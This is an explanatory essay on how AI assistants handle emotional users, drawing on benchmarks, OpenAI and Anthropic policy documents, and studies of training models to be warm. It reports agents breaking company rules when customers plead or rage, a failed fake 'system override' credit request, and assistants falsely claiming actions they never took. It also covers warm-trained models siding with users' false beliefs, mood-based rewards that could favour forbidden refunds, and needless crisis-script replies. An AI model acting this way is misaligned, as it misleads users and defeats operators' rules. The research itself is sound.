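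Devanathan and colleagues found that customers' emotional tone led agents to depart from the company's rules when setting priorities. Tone is often reasonable evidence of how serious a problem is, but the company has already decided what should count. The agent stays on task and in character, and may even keep the same tone, but it does the task wrongly, and somebody else may suffer as a result. For example, a customer who calmly reports a leaked password could end up waiting behind one who is furious about a small billing error.

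Polite requests could influence agents too. In the same benchmark, some customers who weren't entitled to a payment asked the agent to skip the usual steps, for instance by waiving a 72-hour cancellation rule, and roughly nine in ten agents paid them. No agent paid in response to a more obvious trick, a message that posed as a system override and demanded a $500 travel credit. The success of ordinary requests suggests that a company can't protect its rules just by watching for angry customers.

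### Sympathy, apologies and compensation

Singh and colleagues also found that, in every group of models, agents' empathetic replies came with follow-up questions more often than their other replies did. Empathy was associated with lower success when the user was happy and, for most groups, when the user was afraid. It was associated with small gains in several other cases, particularly when the user was sad. The team suggests that sympathy can lengthen a conversation without advancing the task.

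The evidence doesn't show that sympathy caused the extra questions or the failures. Nobody assigned agents to be empathetic or not, and an agent has more reason to express sympathy and ask questions when a conversation is already going badly. Some follow-up questions are also necessary. In Devanathan and colleagues' tests, agents often failed because they had not asked for an important detail.

Shim and colleagues describe how apologies could slow an agent down. All five of their agents apologised much more to impatient users, and the agents that apologised more also tended to have larger drops in success. A reply that contains only an apology uses up one of the 30 steps and leaves the customer waiting, which can set off another outburst and another apology. An agent can avoid this loop by putting the apology in the same message as the result, as the acknowledged fix does for the developer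 with the failing invoice test.

Reassurance can also change what an agent says about the facts, as it did with the paediatrician. Singh and colleagues had a person do some of the agent's tasks to check that they were possible. A nervous shopper asked this person whether an action camera was rugged enough for outdoor use. The shop's records listed only the camera's resolution and colour and whether it was waterproof, and the shop's policy forbade making up information. The person said the camera was rugged enough. The shopper believed this and thanked them for "calming my nerves". The database check cannot detect this kind of error, whether a person or a model makes it.

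Agents can use money in a similar way. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built 2,500 scenarios from public complaints to companies on the social network X. The agent knows only some of the facts at first, and the simulated customer reveals more depending on how the agent responds. Agents often offered compensation before they understood what had gone wrong. They handled complaints much better when the researchers gave them all the customer's information at the start.

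More generous offers didn't mean better service. A judging model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and whether the outcome was fair. Qwen3-32B offered 40% more compensation than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but scored lower overall. Guidance about procedure raised GPT-5's overall score from 3.45 to 3.92 but hardly changed the compensation it offered. Its score for treating the customer well rose even more, from 3.17 to 3.86, so following a procedure didn't make it colder. But all the scenarios involved complaints, so they don't show whether agents are also too quick to offer money to customers who aren't upset.

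### A voice assistant for older adults

The customers in these benchmarks were all simulated, and *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that simulations may miss how sensitive real people are to an AI's behaviour. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between 80 people aged 65 to 80 and ARC, a voice assistant built on GPT-4o. The participants completed 473 sessions and took 9,183 turns over three days.

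ARC had a different job in each of six types of session. Two were check-ins, one about mood and anxiety and one about memory and thinking. The other four covered memory skills, physical health, social life and memories of the past. Every session had a goal, required steps and a defined end, but ARC could choose its own words.

The researchers labelled replies that departed from the session's instructions as *drift* and distinguished several forms:

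- *Content drift* is talk that doesn't serve the session's goal.
- *Functional drift* is doing something that this type of session doesn't allow.
- *Process drift* is a fault in procedure, such as asking several unrelated questions at once or closing the session too early.

They labelled *boundary violations* separately. ARC's instructions set limits on its role, including that it was an AI tool and not a human clinician or caregiver.

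Whether a reply counts as functional drift depends on the assistant's assigned role. Suppose someone tells ARC that they have been lonely, and ARC suggests phoning a friend on Thursday. In a social session, this is part of the job, because ARC is supposed to help people set small social goals. In a mood check-in, the same suggestion is drift, even if ARC keeps the same warm tone and character. In that role, ARC may ask how long the loneliness has lasted and respond supportively, but it may not introduce goals or tell people what to do.

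These sessions invited people to talk about anxiety, loneliness and their past. Viranda and colleagues found that ARC's main fault was leaving out required parts of the session, rather than drifting into something else. This resembles the missed actions in τ-Emotion-Bench. An assistant can stay on topic and sound caring for a whole session without doing everything it was there to do. The study didn't compare calm and distressed participants, and most of them reported only low to moderate symptoms of anxiety and depression, so it can't show how ARC would handle acute distress.

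## When should an assistant put the task aside?

Viranda and colleagues could label where ARC drifted from its task because each type of session had written rules. Researchers can use such rules to judge whether an assistant left its task, but not whether it should have. If a participant had mentioned chest pain during a memory exercise, ARC should have put the exercise aside, even though the session plan called for finishing it.

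### Reasons to carry on

The developer with the failing invoice test asked for help with the test. Adults normally decide what they want help with, and an assistant that changes the subject overrules them, however kindly. Writing "I feel worthless" in passing isn't a request to discuss self-worth. The developer may be especially reluctant to discuss it in a company tool, where a manager might be able to read the logs.

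Fixing the bug may also be the most comforting thing the assistant can do. The developer connects the failing test with being fired, so getting it to pass removes part of the cause of the distress within a minute, while sympathy alone leaves that cause in place. But a fix won't change much if the distress really comes from something else, such as a manager who has already made up their mind or months of feeling worthless.

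A coding assistant may also be bad at counselling. It has little information about the developer's life and can't check on them tomorrow. In one of the case studies by Lu and colleagues, Qwen offered a user endless company and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Models also make the opposite mistake, as Llama did when it answered medical questions with crisis resources. Someone who gets a helpline number after an ordinary complaint may not speak up later about a more serious problem.

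These arguments against changing the subject don't apply to a fix that includes one sympathetic sentence, because the sentence takes almost nothing away from the task.

### Reasons to stop

Protecting someone's life matters more than any task, because death is irreversible and work such as an invoice test can be done later. Few people dispute this when the danger is obvious, but it is harder to decide how much evidence an assistant needs before it interrupts its work.

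Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to ask if the user is safe. Let p be the probability that the user is in danger, b the benefit of asking someone who is, and c the cost of asking someone who isn't. Asking is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × c

Suppose that asking about a user's safety helps a person in danger 1,000 times as much as it bothers a safe user (an invented ratio). The assistant should then ask once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%. Replacing the whole answer with a helpline number is much worse for a safe user. If it is 50 times as bad for them as the question, and helps a person in danger equally, the threshold rises to about 5%. A faint suspicion can therefore be enough reason to ask but not enough to stop helping with the user's bug.

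Tone is only a rough guide to p. Many furious customers need only a refund, but the cheerful user in the test by Sofroniew and colleagues had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and needed urgent help.

A second reason to put the task aside is that the user may mainly want to talk about how they feel. People often approach a hard subject through an easy one, so a developer who wants to tell somebody about a bad morning might start by asking about a bug. The assistant can't know this from one message, but it can fix the bug and leave an opening for the developer to say more.

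Literal answers can also be callous. *EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for scoring the emotional intelligence of spoken assistants, gives the example of a user who sobs while mentioning that they have just read the feedback from a job interview. In one sample reply, the assistant asks for the salary and start date. That would be reasonable if the assistant had only a transcript, since the user's words contained no bad news, but it is a dreadful reply to someone who is sobbing.

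### Pausing, slowing down, handing over and changing role

An assistant can put a task aside in several ways, and an argument for one may not support another.

- It *pauses* the task when it deals with something else first and then returns, as the paediatrician did when the mother asked a question.
- It *changes pace* when it keeps working but in smaller steps, or does the urgent part first. The developer could get the one-line fix now and the advice about storing money as whole cents another day.
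- It *hands over* when it directs the user to a person who can do what it can't, such as a manager, a doctor or a crisis counsellor.
- It *takes on a new role* when it starts acting as the counsellor or friend itself.

In an emergency, a coding assistant has good reason to pause its task and hand the user over to someone who can help, but not to begin a course of therapy, which it lacks the competence to provide. That lack of competence is hardly a reason to avoid slowing the conversation down.

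Transferring a user can also be a way to get rid of them. The agents that Shim and colleagues tested transferred difficult customers far too often. A transfer helps only if the person receiving it is available and able to act, so an assistant that gives a user a phone number should be ready to continue if nobody answers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. For example, a coding tool's instructions often don't cover upset users.

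Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care, one of the revised Spec's five core values, means attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. By this definition, a reply that comforts the user but never mentions the invoice falls short of care, and so does a correct patch sent without acknowledging what the developer said.

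The blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against following instructions "only literally", and also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In OpenAI's example, a user may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. Applied to the developer, this guidance allows the assistant to ask whether something else is wrong, but counts against assuming that the feeling is the real request and dropping the bug.

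The Spec also ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, puts fixed "root" rules first, then OpenAI's system-level rules, the deploying company's instructions, the user's requests, and default guidelines. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version. The deploying company has broad latitude, so it may restrict its assistant to code, and a user's distress doesn't cancel that restriction.

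Tone is more flexible. Context alone can override a guideline; for example, a request to talk like a pirate implies permission to swear. Similarly, an upset message could soften the assistant's default style. Under the 2025 text, a model that can't tell whether a user has changed the subject should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, taking account of cues such as the time between messages. If a developer has just pasted in a failing test, that favours staying with the test.

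For emergencies, the 2025 Spec includes a commitment that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. This commitment covers OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to follow it but doesn't require them to. Those companies must still follow the root rules, which are mostly prohibitions, including ones against causing direct physical harm. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision didn't change the commitments but put less emphasis on physical harm when explaining what root rules are for.

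Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a company may confine Claude to its product, but Claude should always direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look elsewhere. A coding assistant built on Claude could therefore decline to discuss a developer's career, but it should still respond if the developer's life is in danger.

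Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's revision widened the gap. OpenAI removed passages about kindness and loving humanity and described this as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz considers the removal a mistake because loving humanity isn't a style. The two approaches still lead to much the same reply to the invoice message, since both allow a sentence of sympathy and a working fix.

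OpenAI and Anthropic also largely agree on emotional reliance, where a person comes to depend on a chatbot for support. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes ChatGPT as a possible "supportive space" that should also guide people to friends, family or a mental health professional when appropriate. Anthropic lets Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The confidant reply conflicts with both policies because it offers the assistant's permanent company and mentions no one else the person could turn to.

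### How well models handle emergencies

In October 2025, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported OpenAI's estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users expressed suicidal intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The rates among people using a coding tool could be very different, but if the tool is widely used, some of its users will be in one of these states.

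OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update made with more than 170 mental health experts, which reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in tests, the share of replies that met the standards rose from 77% to 91% for suicide, from 27% to 92% for psychosis, and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. After the update, 9% of the replies about suicide still fell short. OpenAI both wrote the standards and trained the model to meet them.

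Transluce, a research organisation that independently evaluates AI systems, ran a larger and more recent test. In August 2026 it published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants, the newest released that July. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes struggled in less clear cases, such as role-play or creative writing about suicide.

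It is also unclear whether an assistant should put the task aside when a user writes "I feel worthless" in the middle of a bug report, because the user may be in crisis or may only be venting. Transluce simulated users in crisis, so its results show how models treat people who need help, but not how often they interrupt people who are only venting. A model could do well on such a test by treating every gloomy message as an emergency.

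### How much empathy do people want?

Developers' rules reflect what companies intend, but users may want something else. For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations in which 109 information workers used language models for matters of their own. The participants recorded beforehand how much empathy they wanted, then rated the model's empathy after individual replies and after whole conversations.

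Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, analysed 672 of these conversations across eight kinds of task. People wanted much more empathy when dealing with personal problems or distressing situations than when learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment. This supports making a coding assistant sparing with sympathy by default. But the developer's message involves both a work assignment (the failing test) and a distressing situation (the fear of being fired). Average ratings for each category can't show which should take priority when a message involves both.

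Shayegani and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.64) between the empathy people perceived and their satisfaction. This doesn't show that adding sympathy makes people happier with the result, because someone whose problem the model has just solved may look back on the whole conversation more favourably and rate its empathy higher.

A request for more empathy needn't be a request to stop working, because empathy involves more than recognising emotions. Suh and colleagues measured seven dimensions of it, including recognising the user's emotions, understanding their perspective and intentions, responding appropriately, and remembering what came before. Participants particularly valued having their perspective and intentions understood and getting a reply tailored to them. An assistant that works out why the total is 99.99 and explains it in terms of the developer's own code shows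 some of this empathy, even if it doesn't mention feelings.

People also differed a great deal in how much empathy they wanted. Those who tended to manage their emotions by rethinking a situation wanted less than others when they brought personal or work problems. A single poor reply substantially lowered a conversation's overall rating. When Suh and colleagues had a language model estimate the participants' ratings on a five-level scale, it got 48.7% of them right. An assistant will often misjudge how much sympathy a stranger wants, which is a reason to keep its first expression of sympathy short and see how the user responds.

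The two papers use the same dataset and share several researchers, so neither independently confirms the other. The participants were office workers typing in English. They said what they wanted before the conversation began, and people might want something different once something has gone wrong.

### One reply, two scores

Benchmark designers also have to decide what counts as a good reply, and they have made opposite decisions. The arithmetic tests by Zhao and colleagues gave no credit for sympathy, so a reply that ignored the user's feelings could get full marks.

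EmoS scores replies from 1 to 4 in ten kinds of situation. In several of them, a reply that handles the request literally gets a 1. In one example, a user says in a slow, sad voice that they have decided to quit their job and will tell their boss next week.

| Score | Reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | Puts the conversation with the boss on the calendar and adds that it will rain on Wednesday |
| 2 | Says that quitting is upsetting, then offers a standard resignation letter |
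| 3 | Notices the sadness and advises taking a few more days to decide |
| 4 | Notices the sadness and offers to draft talking points that clarify the user's concerns |

The best reply acknowledges the sadness and keeps helping with the resignation, but slows the task down and leaves the decision with the user. The order of the middle two replies is more debatable. A user who really has decided might prefer the letter to advice about waiting, and a strict reading of OpenAI's warning against substituting the model's judgment for the user's would also favour the letter.

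In another example, a discouraged user sighs and asks whether to brainstorm ideas or debug old code. The replies scored 2, 3 and 4 all recommend debugging. The reply scored 2 chooses it because the user mentioned it last, while the other two explain that creative work may be more draining in a low mood. A test that checked only the recommendation would score all three the same. The user's mood is relevant to the task here, and an accuracy test built around irrelevant emotional sentences can't measure whether a reply takes it into account.

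The conflict is milder when a user is angry or panicking. For those situations, Wang and colleagues give a reply 1 if it loses emotional control or puts procedural obstacles in the user's way, 2 if it solves the problem but ignores the emotion, and 4 if it calms the user and solves the problem. The plain fix would therefore get 2, despite its full marks for accuracy. The acknowledged fix could score well on both this rubric and accuracy, while the comfort reply couldn't get top marks on either.

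A reply can score highly for sensitivity and still be dishonest. In an example about a late parcel, the top-scoring reply tells an anxious customer that the assistant has contacted the distribution centre and arranged priority delivery. The reply scored 3 has exactly the same words and loses a point only for its mechanical voice. The rubric doesn't cover whether the assistant has actually done these things. An assistant without the necessary tools would be making a false claim, as ChatGPT did when it told Allan Brooks that it had reported their conversation.

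Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write most of the examples and score them according to these rubrics, and experts then selected the test set. They trained a model to predict the scores, and it was correct 83.8% of the time on the test set and 62.9% of the time on real conversations from YouTube. They hope to use the model to train spoken assistants. If they do, their judgment about literal replies will affect how assistants behave as well as how they score.

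### The invoice message, with and without a warning sign

The best default response to the developer's original message is to acknowledge the despair briefly and fix the bug. This gives the developer what they asked for, and if they were only venting, it adds only a few unneeded words. The assistant can also include an invitation such as "If this is about more than the job, you can tell me." If the developer accepts, they have changed the subject themselves, and the assistant can set the bug aside without guessing what they want. A crisis script would be premature, because feeling worthless on a bad morning is common and the message contains no sign of an intention to die.

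If the message ends with "They're about to fire me. I've decided to end my life tonight," the probability of danger is far above any sensible threshold, and the assistant should put the bug aside. It should respond to the statement about suicide first, ask whether the developer is in immediate danger, give the local emergency number and a crisis line, and encourage them to contact somebody who can be with them now. It should do this even if the system prompt limits it to code. Anthropic explicitly rules out withholding this help because of such a limit, and a company that wrote "only discuss code" almost certainly meant to exclude requests such as recipes and homework.

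The assistant can do all this without becoming a different character. It doesn't need to say it has felt the same despair or promise that it will always be there. It must not claim to have alerted anyone unless it has, because a person who believes help is coming may not call for it.

The right response is less clear if the developer answers, "Just fix the test." The assistant could give the one-line fix, since it takes seconds and removes one source of stress, and in the same message ask again whether the developer is safe and who could be with them tonight. Sending only the patch would act as if the danger had passed. Withholding it until they agree to call someone would use it to pressure them and might end the conversation.

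## Can a model be trained to be warm and still keep to its task?

The best default reply to the invoice message contains one warm sentence and a correct patch. A company could try to train a model to reply this way by fine-tuning it on examples, or by scoring its own replies and reinforcing the good ones. Either method may change more than the model's tone. People often soften or withhold unwelcome facts when they want to be kind, so a model that learns kindness from human writing may learn that habit too. Researchers disagree about how much this happens.

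### Five models trained to sound warmer

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation, and told it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o to imitate the new replies.

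The researchers measured warmth by comparing how likely a reply's text was to follow phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it was to follow phrases such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

The test questions covered medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and the models answered in their own words. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for differences between tests and models. All of these averages are below the rise of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

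Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness didn't change the gap significantly, and it shrank to 5.24 points when the user admired or deferred to the model. The warm models were also more likely to accept a mistaken belief. When the user suggested a wrong answer, their error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the message was also emotional.

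In one of the paper's examples, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat. The warm model still answers the question and sounds like an assistant, so it hasn't dropped its task or changed character. But its warmth has changed the facts it gives, as happened when the paediatrician soothed the mother who asked about the danger to her daughter. In some of the other errors, the model may have abandoned its task, because a reply that consoled the user without answering would probably have been counted as wrong.

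The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors to 6.99 points.

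### The cold-style control

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. In 79% of the test conditions, the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones.

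The warm and cold versions of Qwen and Llama were trained with the same settings. For GPT-4o, the team used a lower learning rate in the cold run because training was less stable. The cold GPT-4o may therefore have changed less, which weakens that comparison.

The control shows that these conversations can be written in a style that doesn't harm a model. But it can't show how much harm they do in their original style, because the control's direct style may itself improve accuracy and hide some of the damage.

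### Was it the warmth or the conversations?

Shi and colleagues ran the missing comparison. They suspected the conversations themselves were the cause, because long chats with ChatGPT differ from the short factual questions in the tests. Training on one kind of text can make a model worse at another, a problem known as *distribution shift*.

They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites made with Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. Training on the original replies sharply reduced performance. DeepSeek's score in grade-school mathematics fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Llama's fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose to 41% with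 the warm ones.

Both teams tested trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge. Averaged over those three tests, the models in Shi and colleagues' experiment changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 |

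On average, then, training on the warm replies did no more harm than training on the originals. But that average depends on DeepSeek's result, and warm training was slightly worse for the other two models. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because the trivia test required an exact answer and could mark a correct but chatty reply wrong.

A simple sum shows how the two papers could fit together. Let *d* be the change in accuracy from training on the conversations, *w* the further change from making the replies warm, and *c* the further change from making them cold. If these effects add up, the three kinds of training give:

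- original replies: d
- warm replies: d + w
- cold replies: d + c

Ibrahim and colleagues found that models lost about 7.4 points when trained to be warm, but lost almost nothing or improved when trained to be cold. Shi and colleagues found that training itself, apart from any change in tone, lowered scores by about 6.3 points. If training itself had the same effect in both experiments, warmth accounted for only about one point of the loss, and coldness must have raised scores by at least six. If it had almost no effect in the first experiment, warmth caused almost all of the loss.

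There are good reasons to think that d differed:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617, seen twice | 15,870, seen once |
| Models | five, from 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o | three, all with about 8 billion |
| Comparison training | cold replies, for three models | original replies, for all three models |
| Answers on the shared tests | free text | multiple choice or exact match |
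| Sad users | tested | not tested with these versions |

Shi and colleagues' models processed about five times as many conversations in total as Ibrahim and colleagues' open models, at twice the learning rate. More training on mismatched text should do more damage. Shi and colleagues' tests also left less room for the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, in which a model could give the right answer but gives a kinder one instead. Shi and colleagues didn't test the versions trained on these conversations with emotional messages, so their results don't explain why sadness widened the gap.

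Warmth can reduce accuracy even without mismatched training data, at least in some models and subjects. Shi and colleagues tested this with system prompts alone. As the prompts became warmer, GPT-4o mini's mathematics score fell steadily from 91.5% to 86.1%, and it fell to 84.6% with the warm instructions from the earlier study. Those instructions raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved its medical reasoning score, from 43.4% to 21.7%. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warm system prompts could reduce accuracy, though less consistently than training did.

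Shi and colleagues write that warmth is not the root cause of the damage, but they also attribute it to both the mismatch and the choice of tone. Their results better support the second, more limited claim.

To settle the dispute, researchers could train the same models on the same 1,617 conversations with the original replies and with warm, cold and neutral rewrites by a single model. The neutral rewrites are needed because GPT-4o wrote the warm replies and an earlier ChatGPT wrote the originals, so they differ in author as well as tone. They would keep the settings identical, repeat each run, and ask open-ended questions with and without a sad sentence. If the difference in author is mainly to blame, models trained on the neutral replies should lose about as much accuracy as those trained on the warm ones. If warmth is mainly to blame, the models trained on warm replies should lose much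 more, especially when the question includes a sad sentence.

### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem by using training data closer to the tests and varying the tone. They took 4,803 examples from ten datasets and gave each dataset one of four tones. Mathematics, logic and legal questions got direct answers (39.6% of the examples). Mistaken users got firm corrections (14.6%), medical and safety questions got professional answers (29.1%), and people seeking emotional support got warm ones (16.7%). For comparison, the team trained other versions on the same questions with only warm answers. GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers.

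The results for Llama show gains and losses:

| Test | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| Writing code | 43% | 50% | 32% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Not siding with the user's opinion | 3.7% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Safe replies | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| Medical knowledge | 59% | 59% | 55% |

The honesty results are the best argument for matching the tone. All three models were more honest after training on matched tones than after training on constant warmth, by 15 points for Llama, 29 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. Training on constant warmth also made each model less honest than it had been before. Different questions can't explain the gap between the two kinds of training, because both used the same ones. But GPT-4o wrote the two sets of answers separately, so they may differ in substance as well as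 tone.

These models lost much less accuracy overall than the ones trained on ChatGPT conversations. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between training and tests, but they also used less than a third as many examples, and several came from the training portions of the datasets used for the tests. They didn't train a version with the tone unchanged. When users sounded emotional, Llama's medical score dropped equally little whether the training used matched tones or constant warmth, so matching the tone doesn't explain the improvement.

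Llama's code score fell from 43% to 32%, a loss of about 18 of the 164 problems, which is worrying for a coding assistant. None of the ten training datasets was about writing code. The matched versions also sounded less caring. When the team used six automatic evaluators to score empathy on a separate set of questions, the constantly warm version came first in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The developer's message also shows the limits of assigning one tone to each dataset. It calls for both a direct answer about the failing test and a warm response to the despair, but every reply in the training data has a single assigned tone. Shi and colleagues suggest choosing the tone for each message instead and allowing mixed styles, which would include a reply that acknowledges the despair and gives the fix.

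### Learning from customers who give up

Singh and colleagues, who built τ-Emotion-Bench, also used emotional simulated customers to produce training data. Their method, Tracer, begins with tasks that have a known solution. An agent attempts each task while a simulated customer reacts to its replies. As in the benchmark, the attempt counts as a failure if a dissatisfied customer gives up. Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models to imitate the successful attempts.

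Training Qwen3-8B on 1,958 such conversations raised the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts from 8.4% to 19.8%. When a different model played the customer, that share rose from 22.6% to 37.5%, and average success from 37.6% to 54.7%.

Much of the gain probably comes from practising the relevant kinds of work. The team trained another version of the 8B model on 1,498 conversations from four domains. In three of those domains (airlines, retail and telecoms), its average success rose from 32.8% to 47.8%. In six domains left out of the training, it rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. EnvScaler, a rival method that used 9,000 training conversations, reached 20.8% on those six, though Tracer succeeded in all three attempts slightly more often (8.3% against 7.0%).

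Singh and colleagues think Tracer works because its customers can give up, which filters out agents that ask the user for things they could look up themselves. In nearly 79% of Tracer's training conversations across all ten domains, the agent made more tool calls than follow-up requests to the user. The figure was 55.6% for one rival method's training data and 22.0% for another's. They caution that this evidence is correlational, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

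To test their explanation directly, one could generate a second set of conversations from the same tasks, but with customers who can't give up, and then train the same model on each set.

Tracer doesn't train a model to be warm. The customer's mood can cause an attempt to fail, but making the customer happier earns nothing extra. A curt agent passes if it finishes before the customer loses patience, while one that offers a lot of comfort but makes little progress may fail.

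### Rewarding a better mood

Other researchers make the user's mood the main goal of training. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user with a personality, a background story and a hidden wish. After each reply, the simulator updates the user's mood on a scale from 0 to 100. The final mood, divided by 100, is the model's reward in reinforcement learning.

Researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 500 scenarios. Its average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to that of the best commercial model they tested. Its scores fell from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics and from 70.4 to 68.6 in following instructions, and its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0.

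Those small changes suggest that the model kept its abilities, but they don't show whether it would use them when a user was upset. In training, the model had instructions to chat as if with a friend and to improve the friend's mood or bring them closer. Its style moved towards empathy on a scale from problem-solving to empathy, and it seldom gave advice. That may suit a friend, but a coding assistant with the same habits might comfort an upset user instead of helping with the code.

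The reward can also encourage sycophancy. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the model to agree. The model can improve the user's mood by agreeing, whether or not the user was at fault. In other scenarios, the user wants help reflecting on their own part in what happened, so the training doesn't always favour agreement.

Suppose the developer with the failing test would have a mood score of 60 after a reply that only fixes the code, 75 after one that fixes it and acknowledges their feelings, and 80 after one that only comforts them (these numbers are invented). A reward based on mood alone would favour the reply that only comforts. If the reward were the mood score when the test passed and zero when it failed, the fix with acknowledgement would earn the highest reward. But a realistic simulated developer might be happiest with a working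 patch, and then even a reward based on mood alone would favour the task. Whether rewarding mood conflicts with the task therefore depends on what the simulated users want and on whether anything checks the work.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,222 scenarios of four kinds, including some in which the model shouldn't simply please the user. In *Support*, the user is distressed about something outside the conversation. In *Repair*, the model has made a mistake and must regain the user's trust. In *Charm*, the model tries to build rapport. In *Defense*, it must keep to a boundary while the user presses it to give way.

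The simulator tracks the user's negative emotion and their relationship with the model. Each measure has a starting value, a realistic target and a value that counts as failure, and is scored from −100 to +100. If a user's anger starts at 80, with a target of 50 and a failure value of 100, finishing at 65 scores +50 and finishing at 90 scores −50. The final score is the average of the two measures' scores.

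All 15 models scored below zero on Defense, so on average they left users worse off than before. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best overall score, got +56.5 on Support but −14.6 on Defense. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues sampled, some models refused rigidly with little comfort or explanation, while others wrote long, polite replies that didn't address the user's concern.

The team then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for the final result and extra credit for individual replies. For each reply, they calculated

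r = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (improvement in relationship / 100)

They subtracted the conversation's average r from each reply's r, multiplied the difference by 15 and added it to the credit from the final result. A reply that lowers anger by 20 and improves the relationship by 10 has an r of 0.15. If the average is 0.05, that reply gets 1.5 extra. Subtracting the average makes the extra credit add up to zero over the conversation, so it shifts credit between replies without changing the total.

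This training raised the model's average score from −22.4 to +22.4, and its Defense score from −21.4 to +0.2. When tested with a different simulator, the model also improved, from −23.7 to +16.6. Its scores in science, coding and following instructions changed by less than two points. On a hard mathematics test, its score fell from 70.0 to 67.9, and a larger model's fell from 73.3 to 69.6.

A better Defense score doesn't prove that a model keeps boundaries better. The formula counts only the user's emotion and relationship, so an agent might raise its score by giving an angry customer a refund that the rules forbid. An agent that refuses correctly may also leave the customer a little angrier. Telling these cases apart would require a separate check of the company's records.

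Crediting replies individually could also discourage necessary but annoying steps. A customer asked to prove their identity before discussing a bill may become more irritated at that point, even if the conversation ends well. The reply that asks for proof would then lose credit relative to the others, although skipping that step would break the company's rules.

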